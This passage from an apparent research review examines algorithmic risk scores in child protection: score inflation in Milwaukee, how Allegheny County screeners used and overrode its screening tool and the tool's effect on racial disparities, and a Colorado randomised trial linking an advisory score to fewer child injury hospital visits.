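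The payment rule was therefore probably the main cause of the exaggeration, but CANS also had faults, such as excluding anything more than 30 days old. Foster homes would still have been scarce if the state had separated payments from scores. If the state guaranteed a foster parent's rate for the whole placement, foster parents would no longer be paid less for helping a child improve, but there would be an even stronger incentive to exaggerate the first assessment. A higher basic rate would weaken that incentive but cost the state more.

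These studies cover one agency, and practices vary between states. Other Wisconsin agencies that use the same payment rule probably face similar pressures, as would any programme that pays people according to needs they report themselves. It is much less certain that staff elsewhere would respond the same way, particularly if the basic rate were adequate or someone else did the assessment.

The extent of the practice in Milwaukee is also unknown. Eighteen of 20 interviewees knew about it, but that does not show how many scores caseworkers had changed. The researchers did not interview foster parents, who might have said that the original scores were too low. To find out, the state could ask assessors with no stake in the payment to reassess a sample of children and compare their scores with the ones on file.

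## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Caseworkers in Milwaukee scored each child themselves, so they could change an answer to change the result. A predictive risk model makes this harder because it computes its score from records that public agencies already hold. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, introduced one on its child protection hotline in August 2016. For families with the highest scores, the county also made investigation the default.

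Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped similar models from private companies after brief trials, partly because of high error rates (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). Allegheny County published documentation on its model and gave outside researchers access to its data and offices, so the evidence of how the tool changed the screener's job is unusually good.

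### The job before August 2016

Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. Screeners decide whether to investigate the other reports, most of which allege neglect. These discretionary referrals made up 85 per cent of all referrals in the data that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

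Before the county adopted the tool, a screener made a recommendation on each referral and a supervisor reviewed it. Screeners could look up everyone named in the referral in the county's data warehouse, which held foster care histories, arrest records and much else. The county expected screeners to review this information but gave them little guidance on how to use it and could not check whether they had looked at it. Screeners and supervisors told the researchers that they relied mainly on the child's age and the allegation.

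Screeners did not find out what happened to the families afterwards, except in rare cases where a child had died or nearly died, so they could do the job for years without learning whether they did it well.

Allegheny County's human services department says the tool is meant to miss fewer children at risk of maltreatment, reduce intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and make screeners' use of data more consistent (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

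### From county records to a score

The developers trained the model on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, using information in the records to predict two outcomes within two years: the child's removal from home if the county investigated, and another referral if it did not. They dropped the second outcome in 2018. The model estimates a probability for each child and converts it into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of the ranking. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 per cent for predicted risk, but doesn't mean that removal is likely. The model does not use race as an input.

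Suppose the teacher's call about the hungry seven-year-old came to Pittsburgh, and the teacher did not mention a bruise. Mentioning one might have made an investigation compulsory. The screener takes the details, searches the records and runs the tool, which uses records on everyone named in the referral, including the boy's mother and siblings. In this invented example, it gives the boy a score of 13, his older brother 11 and his two-year-old sister 18.

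The screener sees only the result for the highest-scoring child. Because that score is above 17 and the family includes a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The county will investigate unless a supervisor approves an override and records the reasons. If the sister had scored 17, the screener would have seen the number and could have recommended for or against an investigation.

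The county added a low-risk protocol in November 2018, which recommends screening out some low-scoring referrals that involve only older children. Staff can override it without a supervisor's approval. As in South Australia, staff can more easily depart from the tool to increase intervention than to reduce it.

The high-risk protocol covers the top three scores, or 15 per cent of the ranking, but one high-scoring child is enough to trigger it for a whole family. It applied to 26 per cent of children in discretionary referrals between August 2016 and May 2018 (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*). The investigators who visit families do not see the score, so it can affect their decisions only by changing which families they visit.

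### Decisions moved towards the score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers 11,802 discretionary referrals from the 19 months before the tool was introduced and the 17 months after. The share that staff screened in stayed at about 45 per cent, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as its resources allowed.

The tool changed which families the county investigated. The researchers calculated the scores that earlier referrals would have received. Before the tool was introduced, staff screened in 58 per cent of the referrals that would have triggered the high-risk protocol. Afterwards, they screened in 71 per cent of such referrals and fewer of those with low or moderate scores.

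Staff screened in only 66 per cent of the referrals that displayed the high-risk notice, so supervisors overrode the default in about a third of them. Cheng and colleagues, who counted children instead of referrals and used recalculated scores, put the override rate at 21 per cent.

Investigations also became somewhat more productive, with the share that led to no services and had no link to an existing case falling from 63 to 56 per cent. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have influenced them. But the families who came to the county's attention may have changed over the same period, and opening a case shows that an investigator thought a family needed services, not that a child had been harmed.

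The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince to evaluate the tool. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the pair's 2019 report, accuracy improved for children whom staff screened in but may have fallen slightly for those they screened out. The evaluation followed the tool for only 17 months, which limited its ability to detect effects.

### When the tool displayed the wrong scores

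During the same 17 months, a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Database queries sometimes returned zero when a family did have a record, so the model could miss part of the family's history with child protection. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct. The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how screeners respond to wrong scores about real children, which would have been unethical to test deliberately.

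Staff did not simply follow the score, because they treated referrals with the same displayed score differently depending on whether it was correct. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. Referrals that should have triggered the high-risk protocol were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the protocol notice appeared.

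Investigators' decisions suggest that the screeners were right not to rely on these low scores. Among the referrals they investigated in the same 11-to-15 range, investigators opened cases for more than half of those that had been scored too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They screened in 57 per cent of the referrals that displayed the high-risk notice by mistake, not far below the 66 per cent for all referrals that displayed it. Below the top scores, there was no clear sign that they corrected overestimates.

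Green acknowledged this study as an exception to the evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly. It is good evidence about one type of error, in which the model missed records that the screeners could open. A long family history is hard to overlook. The screeners would have had no comparable way to notice that the model had given too much weight to a correct record.

The study also can't show that anyone recognised a score as wrong, because a screener who read the file carefully and largely ignored the score would have made the same decisions. In either case, the children were protected only because someone still read the file.

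De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without it, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about fading skills. But this may not be a bad thing, since a good score helps a newcomer more than a veteran.

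### What screeners rely on

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched hotline staff at work and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. At least four of the screeners had never done the job without the tool. Cheng and colleagues drew on the same 2021 visits, so the interviews in the two papers are not independent evidence.

Staff said they based their decisions mainly on the details of the allegation and the circumstances of the report. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score even if the child is in no danger. One screener set aside a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade. In another case, staff thought a father's records had raised the score, although he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff also investigated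 a low-scoring family because of concerns about a visiting relative whom the model did not account for.

The researchers also watched a screener handle a referral with a score of 20 for the family of a boy who was already in custody. The screener wanted to screen it out because an investigation would achieve nothing. Another family scored only 11, but the mother was allegedly using drugs, a child had missed school and children had serious dental problems. The screener recommended an investigation, explaining that one or two of these concerns would not have been enough. Lipsky had this kind of judgement in mind when he argued that officials' work is too complicated for instructions written in advance.

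Some staff used the score when they were undecided, and one relied on it more when in a hurry. One screener found it a useful check on personal bias in reports of things like a dirty house, where it is hard to separate risk from disapproval. Another thought the office's decisions had become more consistent. Staff generally disregarded mid-range scores, which were little help.

Several staff members said the score never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched one of them switch from screening a family out to screening it in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low to trigger the protocol. The screener had formed a view before seeing the score, as Green recommends, but this did not prevent the switch. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to rely on what staff say about whether the score influences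 them.

### Guessing how the score works

Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even though the county had published detailed documents about it. The county deliberately told them little because it worried they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The experience in Milwaukee suggests this concern was reasonable.

Staff tried to work out for themselves how the tool produced its scores. They bet on what a family's score would be, discussed surprising results with each other, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how the score changed. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 without any apparent change in the information.

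Staff were right that earlier referrals and very young children raise the score. But they also believed that adding people to a referral always raised it, when the model gives a negative weight to the number of children. A supervisor blamed high scores partly on families' use of public assistance, which the model had stopped including in 2018. One screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then added new ones to a referral and saw the score go up.

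These mistakes matter because staff used their theories to decide when a score was too high. A supervisor who wrongly attributes a high score to family size may dismiss a warning about something else.

The guessing games may also have affected what screeners learned. Screeners found out immediately whether they had guessed the score correctly, but still seldom found out what had happened to the child. This kind of practice is better suited to teaching someone how the model behaves than how to recognise danger. The researchers measured neither skill, so it is unclear whether the games had this effect.

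Keeping the model's workings from staff did not entirely prevent manipulation. One staff member avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when selecting allegation types, to keep the score from rising unfairly. Still, screeners have much less room to manipulate scores than the caseworkers in Milwaukee did, because most of the inputs come directly from the records.

### The pressure not to override

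Allegheny County DHS says screeners always have discretion over how to use the score, but several staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not feel entirely free to disagree with it. The county's analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Staff did not know of any official limit on overrides but sensed that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. Some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

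Staff who override the tool also have to write down their reasons, which the designers hoped would encourage reflection and produce useful feedback. Staff found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some had stopped offering feedback and believed they now disagreed with the tool less often than before.

There was also pressure to screen families out. Caseworkers complained about having to investigate families who did not seem to need it, and supervisors found it hard to explain these decisions because caseworkers do not see the score. One supervisor screened out a family with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener thought that always following the tool would require at least 50 per cent more caseworkers. That is probably too high, since the figures from Stapleton and colleagues imply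 that investigating every child with a score of 15 or more would have increased the number of children investigated by about a quarter.

The county has good reason to monitor overrides, because if staff could ignore the default without explanation, managers would again be unable to tell whether anyone had considered a family's history. The override rates also show that staff often disagreed with the default, at least in the first two years. But a supervisor who approves an investigation to avoid an awkward meeting is not providing the independent check that the county says it has.

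### Present danger and future removal

Screeners want to know whether a child is safe now, but the model predicts whether the child will be removed within two years. The designers chose this longer period to complement the screeners' focus on immediate danger. Some staff thought such a forecast had no place in their decisions, while others were willing to consider it but did not know how. If a caller says there is no food in the house today, for example, it isn't obvious how a two-year forecast should affect the response.

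Removal is also an imperfect measure of harm. Staff told Cheng and colleagues that some children enter care because of conflict with their parents, not abuse, and that removal is the wrong response for many families with real problems. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement makes removal more likely, because no one else can remove a child. Research by the developers suggests that children with higher scores have more hospital admissions for injuries, so the score does seem to reflect more than the agency's own practices. But this pattern across many children may not help a screener with a particular call.

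A related criticism is that the model uses records of public services. The county has records of treatment that it pays for, but a family with private insurance can see a therapist without appearing in its data. Six screeners and three supervisors thought that the tool overestimated the risk for families with a lot of official contact and underestimated it for others. The county had responded to concerns about poverty by pointing out that receiving public benefits was associated with lower scores for 45 per cent of families. It later removed benefits from the model, but kept criminal justice and public mental health records. Some of these records lower the score. For example, a record of a neurotic disorder reduces it slightly, although one of substance abuse raises it slightly.

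The screener therefore has to judge whether a family's score is high because a child is in danger or because the family is well documented. This is difficult because the tool does not show which records contributed to the score.

### Did the tool widen or narrow racial disparities?

About 13 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but around half of referrals involve a Black child. Black families also tend to have more contact with public services, so a model that uses records of those services could increase the disparity.

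Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff made while using the tool with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screening rates for Black and white children, compared with 9 points in the staff's actual decisions. The county then supplied corrected data, and the same team recalculated the figures.

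| Share of children screened in (corrected data) | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, from January 2015 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, same period (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Some staff said they deliberately took into account biased reporting of Black families. Others said they considered only the facts of each case and that any effect on the gap was unintended. The original paper also reported that the score alone was more accurate than the staff, but Stapleton and colleagues withdrew that claim because the staff were slightly more accurate in the corrected data.

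Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to make decisions without people. The tool's hypothetical gap also depends on the cut-off. Of the cut-offs that Cheng and colleagues tried, 15 produced one of the largest gaps, although the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off. The comparison is still useful as a warning to any agency tempted to save money by automating the decision.

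Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screening decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to be screened in than those involving White children. The gap narrowed by 3.3 points after the tool was introduced. Among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the default usually applies, it narrowed by 6 points from about 9. Among 29 screeners who had handled enough referrals in both periods, the size of the racial gap also varied less from one screener to another after the tool was introduced.

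The gap in removals within three months also fell, by 1.7 points, or about half. This result is less certain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. However, it has the advantage of a comparison group, the abuse reports that the county must investigate regardless of the tool's score.

### How both findings can be true

A score with a wider racial gap than the staff's own decisions can still make those decisions more equal. In an invented example, 60 of 100 referrals involving Black children have high scores, compared with 40 of 100 involving White children. Without the tool, staff investigate 35 per cent of the lower-scoring referrals in both groups, 70 per cent of the high-scoring referrals involving Black children and 60 per cent of the high-scoring referrals involving White children. They therefore investigate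 56 referrals involving Black children and 45 involving White children, a gap of 11 points.

The agency then makes investigation the default for high-scoring referrals, and staff investigate 80 per cent of them in both groups. The totals rise to 62 and 53, so the gap falls to 9 points. If the agency followed the score alone, it would investigate 60 Black referrals and 40 White ones, a gap of 20 points. The tool has made the staff's decisions more equal, and they are still more equal than decisions based on the score alone would be.

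In the example, the default helps because staff had been overlooking high-scoring White families. The results from Allegheny County fit this explanation and suggest that much of the change came from the default, not just from the information in the score. In Colorado, where a similar score was only advisory, *Better Together* (2025) found that racial disparities narrowed among low-risk children instead.

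The two research teams' figures are harder to reconcile on the size of the change. In the corrected data in the table, the gap between Black and white children fell by only 0.7 points after the tool's introduction, compared with 3.3 points in Rittenhouse and colleagues' analysis. They counted referrals instead of children and used a much longer comparison period, which may explain some of the difference. In their year-by-year results, the overall gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again. The improvement lasted only among the highest-scoring referrals, which is the more convincing finding.

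Cheng and colleagues warn that other changes in policy or in the families reported could have affected the gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no other change to screening that coincided with the tool's introduction. They add that a rival explanation would have to account for why the effect was concentrated among high-scoring referrals. Their argument is reasonable, but they had no comparison group for screening decisions to test it against.

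Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, who wrote the 2026 paper with one other researcher, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. They disclose all this, and other researchers can apply to the county for the data. The paper's results would still be more persuasive if a team with no stake in the tool reproduced them.

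### Whether children were better off

The county could have narrowed the racial gap without helping children, by ignoring Black children in danger or by investigating White families for no reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at referrals that staff had screened out but in which a child was removed within six months. These fell from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent of referrals involving White children, and from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent of those involving Black children. Investigations that did not lead to a removal within six months also became slightly less common for both groups.

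These are encouraging signs, but the first measure would improve whenever the county investigated more of the families at high risk of removal, even if the investigations didn't help the children. The default also led to more investigations of the highest-scoring families that did not end in removal. The researchers argue that some of these families probably received useful help. Others may have been frightened by an investigation that didn't help them, and the data can't show how many.

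### The tool in 2026

The county was still using the tool in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in a paper revised that May, describe it as current practice and say its third version, in place since July 2019, is the latest.

The referral data stop in September 2019, and the staff interviews date from 2021. By 2026 the tool had been in use for ten years, and fewer screeners are likely to remember the job without it. The staff who screened in high-risk families despite falsely low scores in 2016 and 2017 had learned to work without a score. The published studies do not show whether their successors would also screen in such families.

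## A randomised trial of an advisory risk score in Colorado

Most of the evidence on Allegheny County's tool compares decisions before and after the county adopted it, so other changes in those years could explain part of the difference. One of Colorado's largest counties tested a similar score more rigorously by randomly choosing the families for which staff could see it. The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report the results in *Better Together*, which they have revised several times.

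In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose scores were available to staff had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. Yet having the score did not lead staff to investigate more families overall or to investigate high-scoring families more often. The score seems to have helped in some way other than by guiding decisions about whom to investigate.

### The morning meeting

In this county, most referrals wait until the next weekday morning, when three or four teams review them. Each team has about six social workers, including at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family in the agency's records while another types the main points into a shared document, and the team talks, for about 20 minutes on average, until everyone agrees on whether to investigate. Teams screen in about 30 per cent of referrals and arrange voluntary help for some of the other families,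 but many of the rest never learn that anyone reported them.

During the trial, someone read out the caller's account before the team checked the tool. A team member, usually the supervisor, then entered the referral number. For some families, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child, with the highest score displayed most prominently. For others, it showed no score, and the team carried on as usual.

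As in Allegheny, the score ranked children by their predicted chance of removal from home within two years. The screen showed this chance as 48 per cent for a child with a score of 20, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and less than 0.5 per cent for a score of 1. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, which staff could also look up, and did not use the new allegation.

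Staff knew what the model included and had contributed to its design. Their training used examples to show why they should not decide by the score alone. For example, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if it has no history with the child. It should not investigate if the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, even though a child with a long history could have a high score.

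Managers encouraged teams to consult the tool but did not require or monitor its use and, unlike in Allegheny, no score triggered a default. Teams recorded a score in 73 per cent of the cases where one was available, and they may have looked at others without recording them.

### What the researchers compared

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. The software assigned each household to one of two groups at its first report, and the household was meant to stay in that group for any later reports. In another Colorado trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomised by team and day, so a family's score could be available for one report and not the next.

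Grimon and Mills calculated intention-to-treat estimates, which compare everyone offered a treatment with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The treatment group therefore included children whose teams had access to a score but never looked at it. Leaving these children out could have distorted the comparison, because teams may have skipped the tool when a case was obviously urgent or minor. An agency can use an intention-to-treat estimate to predict the effect of offering staff the tool, but the estimate understates the effect of seeing a score.

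To measure harm, the researchers used hospital records from across the state, which did not depend on the agency's own decisions. Starting 30 days after the referral, they counted six kinds of visit for each child:

- urgent and emergency visits
- visits for injuries
- emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented, such as some for asthma
- visits involving exposure to drugs or other substances
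- visits for assault or self-harm
- visits in which the hospital recorded maltreatment.

The 30-day gap was meant to exclude medical care that resulted from the investigation itself.

They then combined the six counts into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they calculated how many standard deviations a child's count was from the average (a standard deviation measures how much children typically differ). They averaged the six results and rescaled the average so that one unit again equalled one standard deviation. The index gives each kind of visit equal weight, although some are much rarer than others. One visit can also add to several counts. For example, a teenager's visit to the emergency room after an assault adds to at least three.

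| Outcome | Score unavailable | Difference when available | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | Yes (p = 0.046) |
| Hospital visits for injuries, per 1,000 children | About 160 | −34 | No (p = 0.068) |
| Children with any hospital visit | 41% | −0.5 points | No |
| Children reported to the agency again | 61% | −1.8 points | No |
| Children removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | No |

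A p-value of 0.046 means that if the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 4.6 per cent of such trials. The injury result is less certain, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 65 fewer visits per 1,000 children. If the tool had no effect when teams did not record a score, its effect when they did record one was larger, about 0.07 standard deviations on the harm index.

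Much of the improvement was among the children with the most serious or frequent hospital visits. When the score was available, about two thirds fewer children were in the worst 1 per cent of the index, while the share with any hospital visit hardly changed. Only about 47 children were in this group, so a few cases had a large influence on the result.

Hospital visits for less urgent problems did not fall. They probably would have fallen if parents had been avoiding hospitals for fear of another report, which would have made their children look safer than they were.

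### How a score can help staff who do not follow it

In an invented example, a team considers ten families over several weeks, all with a score of 17. Three of the families have a child in serious danger, and the team has time to investigate three. Without the score, the team spends much of each meeting piecing together old reports and investigates the families with the longest histories, only one of which has a child in serious danger.

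With the score, the team can quickly see that all ten families have worrying histories, so it spends more of each meeting on what the caller has just reported. In one family, a violent former partner moved back in last week. In another, the children have gone to live with a parent the agency knows little about. The team again investigates three families, and this time two of them have a child in serious danger.

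In both cases, the team investigates three out of ten families with a score of 17, so a graph of investigations by score would show no change. The improvement comes from choosing differently among families with the same score, because the score has changed how the team uses its other information.

Grimon and Mills express this idea in a mathematical model. Staff form an impression of how much danger a child is in, but it includes some error. Sensible staff therefore settle on an estimate between their impression and the average for similar children:

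estimate = (1 − γ) × average + γ × impression

The weight γ (gamma) is the variance of children's true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. γ gets closer to 1 as the impression becomes more reliable.

Suppose the average risk is 4 on some scale and a child's true risk is 8. The team's impression is also 8, but the team doesn't know that this is correct. If true risk and the error in the team's impressions both have a variance of 4, γ is 0.5 and the team estimates the child's risk at 6. If the tool clarifies the family's history and reduces the variance of the error to 1, γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 7.2. The team then underestimates the risk by 0.8 instead of 2. In the model, harm grows with the square of the underestimate, so harm falls from 4 to 0.64.

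The model shows how a score could reduce harm even when staff don't follow it, but it assumes that the tool makes their impressions more reliable. It also assumes that overestimating risk does a child no harm, although an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family.

### The children whom teams screened out

If teams with the score chose better, they should have left fewer endangered children without an investigation. The researchers could test this because they had assigned access to the score at random, so the two groups should have started with similar numbers of children in danger. If the children who were not investigated in one group later suffered less harm, the teams in that group had probably been better at recognising which children were safe.

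The January 2025 version of the paper measured hospital outcomes for a smaller sample of 3,431 children. Among screened-out children, the harm index was 0.074 standard deviations lower when the team had the risk score, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children screened in by teams with the score, compared with 6 per cent of those screened in by teams without it. The agency did not give investigators the score, although they could have found it in the meeting notes.

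The fall in the overall harm index suggests that investigations protected some children, or led to help that did. If investigations had no effect, the teams' better choices would only have moved endangered children from the screened-out group to the screened-in group, and the average across both would have stayed the same.

The test would be misleading if the score had improved the voluntary help that some screened-out families received, because that help could have made their children safer. The researchers found little sign that these services changed. Some screened-out families were also investigated after a later report, but the result was similar, though less precise, for children whom teams never screened in during the trial.

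### What the teams discussed

The teams' notes give some idea of how the meetings changed when the score was available. The share of children whose notes mentioned siblings, other children or custody rose from 59.2 to 63.3 per cent (p = 0.059). The share whose notes used words about timing and change, such as "immediate", "previous", "new" or "now", rose by 4.3 points from 65.1 per cent (p = 0.039). Discussions were about a minute shorter on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

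The improvements were mostly in complex referrals, including those where staff wrote that they were uncertain. This fits the explanation, because a team considering a simple referral has less to gain from spending its time differently.

In the Norwegian offices, the Kvello template drew attention to the factors it listed, whereas the Colorado score seems to have drawn attention to information it left out. This may be because the Colorado staff knew the model did not use the new allegation, so they knew what was left for them to assess. Allegheny's screeners had to guess how their tool worked, and some guessed wrong.

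The evidence that the score reduced harm by changing what people paid attention to is still the weakest part, and the abstract of the August 2025 version of *Better Together* describes it as "suggestive". The researchers assigned the score at random but could not do the same for what people paid attention to, so they cannot show that talking more about custody or recent changes led to better decisions. The score might have reduced harm in another way and changed the conversation as a side effect.

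The word counts are also crude. The timing words cover both old reports and new events, so an increase does not show that teams shifted from one to the other. References to siblings may have increased partly because the screen listed every child's score, so a team could mention a "younger child" while reading out the numbers without thinking any harder about that child.

### The best evidence of a change for the better

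Despite these doubts, the trial is the strongest evidence so far that a decision-support tool can change child protection work for the better. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a new policy, a new manager or a different mix of families explains the results. Data on the main outcome came from hospitals, which had no obvious reason to treat the two groups differently. In Queensland and Milwaukee, researchers had to rely largely on what staff said and on scores staff had entered.

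The Colorado results also fit the argument that a tool affects more than the step it was designed for. The score summarised family history, but the benefit seems to have come from how teams handled everything else. Evaluators who checked only whether staff followed the score would have found almost no effect.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found a more straightforward benefit in a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. When they received a risk score, more of the children at highest predicted risk entered foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Little changed for lower-risk children.

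The Northampton result supports the broader claim that scores can help staff make better decisions. But Baron and colleagues found that decisions moved towards the score, as in Allegheny, so their trial does not confirm the less obvious explanation from Colorado. Later reports are also a less independent measure than hospital visits.

### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if staff had relied on the score alone and investigated the highest-scoring families. The trial could not test this directly, because state law requires staff to investigate some low-scoring families and prevents them from investigating some high-scoring ones.

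The researchers took the children whose scores had been unavailable and ranked them by the score they would have received. They then imagined that the agency had investigated the top 30 per cent, about the same share as the teams actually investigated.

| | The score would investigate | The score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
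| **The team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigation | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, because it treats every investigation that the score would have missed as useless. In the bottom left cell, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits, applying each one equally to every child, but did not let any child's harm fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

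Under these assumptions, the score alone was bound to look at least as good as teams without it, so comparing those two is not very informative. It is more useful to compare the score alone with the teams that could see it. Children did slightly better under those teams, unless the researchers assumed an unrealistically large benefit from an investigation, but the difference could have been due to chance. The August 2025 abstract's claim that staff with the tool "outperformed the algorithm on its own" is stronger than these figures justify.

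The score was also at a disadvantage because it did not use any information about the new allegation. The result is a good reason not to automate decisions with this model, but a model that used the allegation might have done better.

The researchers also asked whether the county should adopt a default like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. When teams could not see the score, screened-out children who would have scored 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Investigating all of them might have prevented some of this harm. When teams could see the score, the harm index for screened-out children who scored 20 was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). These teams had apparently identified many of the endangered children without a rule, so a default would have added less. A default could be more useful in a county where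 staff ignored the score.

Removing staff from the decision would probably also have increased some disparities. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without it, with no clear sign that it would have reduced harm more.

### Black children with low scores

The largest change in who was investigated involved Black children with below-median scores. Teams were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with below-median scores when the score was unavailable, and 2 points more likely when it was available. Among children with above-median scores, the gap between Black children and other children was about 11 points with or without the score.

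The mathematical model offers an explanation. If staff overestimate the average risk for Black children, they will overestimate an individual child's risk whenever they rely on that average. A low score could give them the confidence to rely on what they know about the child instead.

But only 170 of the children were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children. The agency had no record of race for 29 per cent of the sample. When the researchers used hospital records to identify more Black children, the change was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. It was also not significant in the analysis they had registered in advance, which used the full range of scores instead of dividing them at the median. The 13-point reduction in the racial gap across all scores could also have been due to chance. The trial gives some reason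 to hope that a score can reduce unnecessary investigations of Black families, but it is too small to settle the question.

### How secure is the main result?

The main result only just meets the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers chose the types of hospital visit in September 2022, before they received the records, but had not decided in advance how to combine them. Several other reasonable methods also showed less harm, with p-values from 0.027 to 0.100. An index based on whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, showed a smaller reduction that was not significant. The consistent direction is reassuring, but the evidence is not strong enough to rule out chance with much confidence.

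The estimate has also changed between versions. In January 2025, *Better Together* reported a 29 per cent fall in injury visits, and the abstract still gave that figure in August. The January version measured hospital outcomes only for children reported in the first year of the trial, to allow time for harm to appear, but the researchers had not planned this restriction. The February 2026 version includes all 4,681 children and gives 21 per cent. This is the better figure to quote because it doesn't depend on the unplanned restriction, although the researchers had only a few months of hospital records for the last children to join.

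An earlier draft included 544 more children and reported that teams with the score became slightly less inclined to investigate as scores rose (p = 0.098). The researchers removed these children because their cases had gone to an overflow team, whose notes showed that it had not used the tool. The reason is sensible, but the finding that the score left the pattern of investigations unchanged depends partly on a decision made after the trial. A strict intention-to-treat analysis might have kept these children. If the score made no difference to them, including them would reduce the estimated effect on harm by about a tenth, which might make it statistically insignificant.

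The random assignment also had errors. For the first few months, the software overwrote some children's original groups, so the researchers excluded 238 children. An attempted fix in March 2021 introduced another error. If the records did not name a child's mother, the software assigned each sibling separately. It then made the score available for the whole family if it was available for any sibling. Three siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of going without a score (½ × ½ × ½), instead of one in two.

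Larger families without a named mother were therefore more likely to have a score available. The researchers adjusted for family size among the 843 children affected, which should correct the imbalance. The repair also moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. When the researchers made a deliberately unfavourable assumption about the children who switched groups, the estimated reduction in harm shrank to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.101). The groups in the final sample looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could check, including earlier hospital visits.

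The tool's developers were closely involved in the trial. Their organisation, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, carried out the random assignment and supplied the scores. The trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, the developers of Allegheny's tool. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, and their funding came from a Princeton University research centre. Nothing suggests that the developers influenced the findings, but a fully independent trial would be more convincing.

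The claim that the tool pays for itself calls for the same caution. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The researchers estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 per cent for harm and saved at least $62,500 in public spending for each, or $1.25 million in total. They assume that each child escaped maltreatment, but hospital visits can't establish that. If a quarter of the estimated savings were real, they would come to $312,500, about $32,500 more than the tool cost.

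The result may also depend on the county, where the population is 92 per cent white and richer than the national average, and staff decide in teams. A colleague can point out that a high score reflects old problems, or ask about a child nobody has mentioned. A screener working alone on a hotline has no such help. The researchers found some signs that larger teams benefited more, but the differences in harm reduction were too uncertain to show that team size mattered.

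### Discretion, skill and longer use

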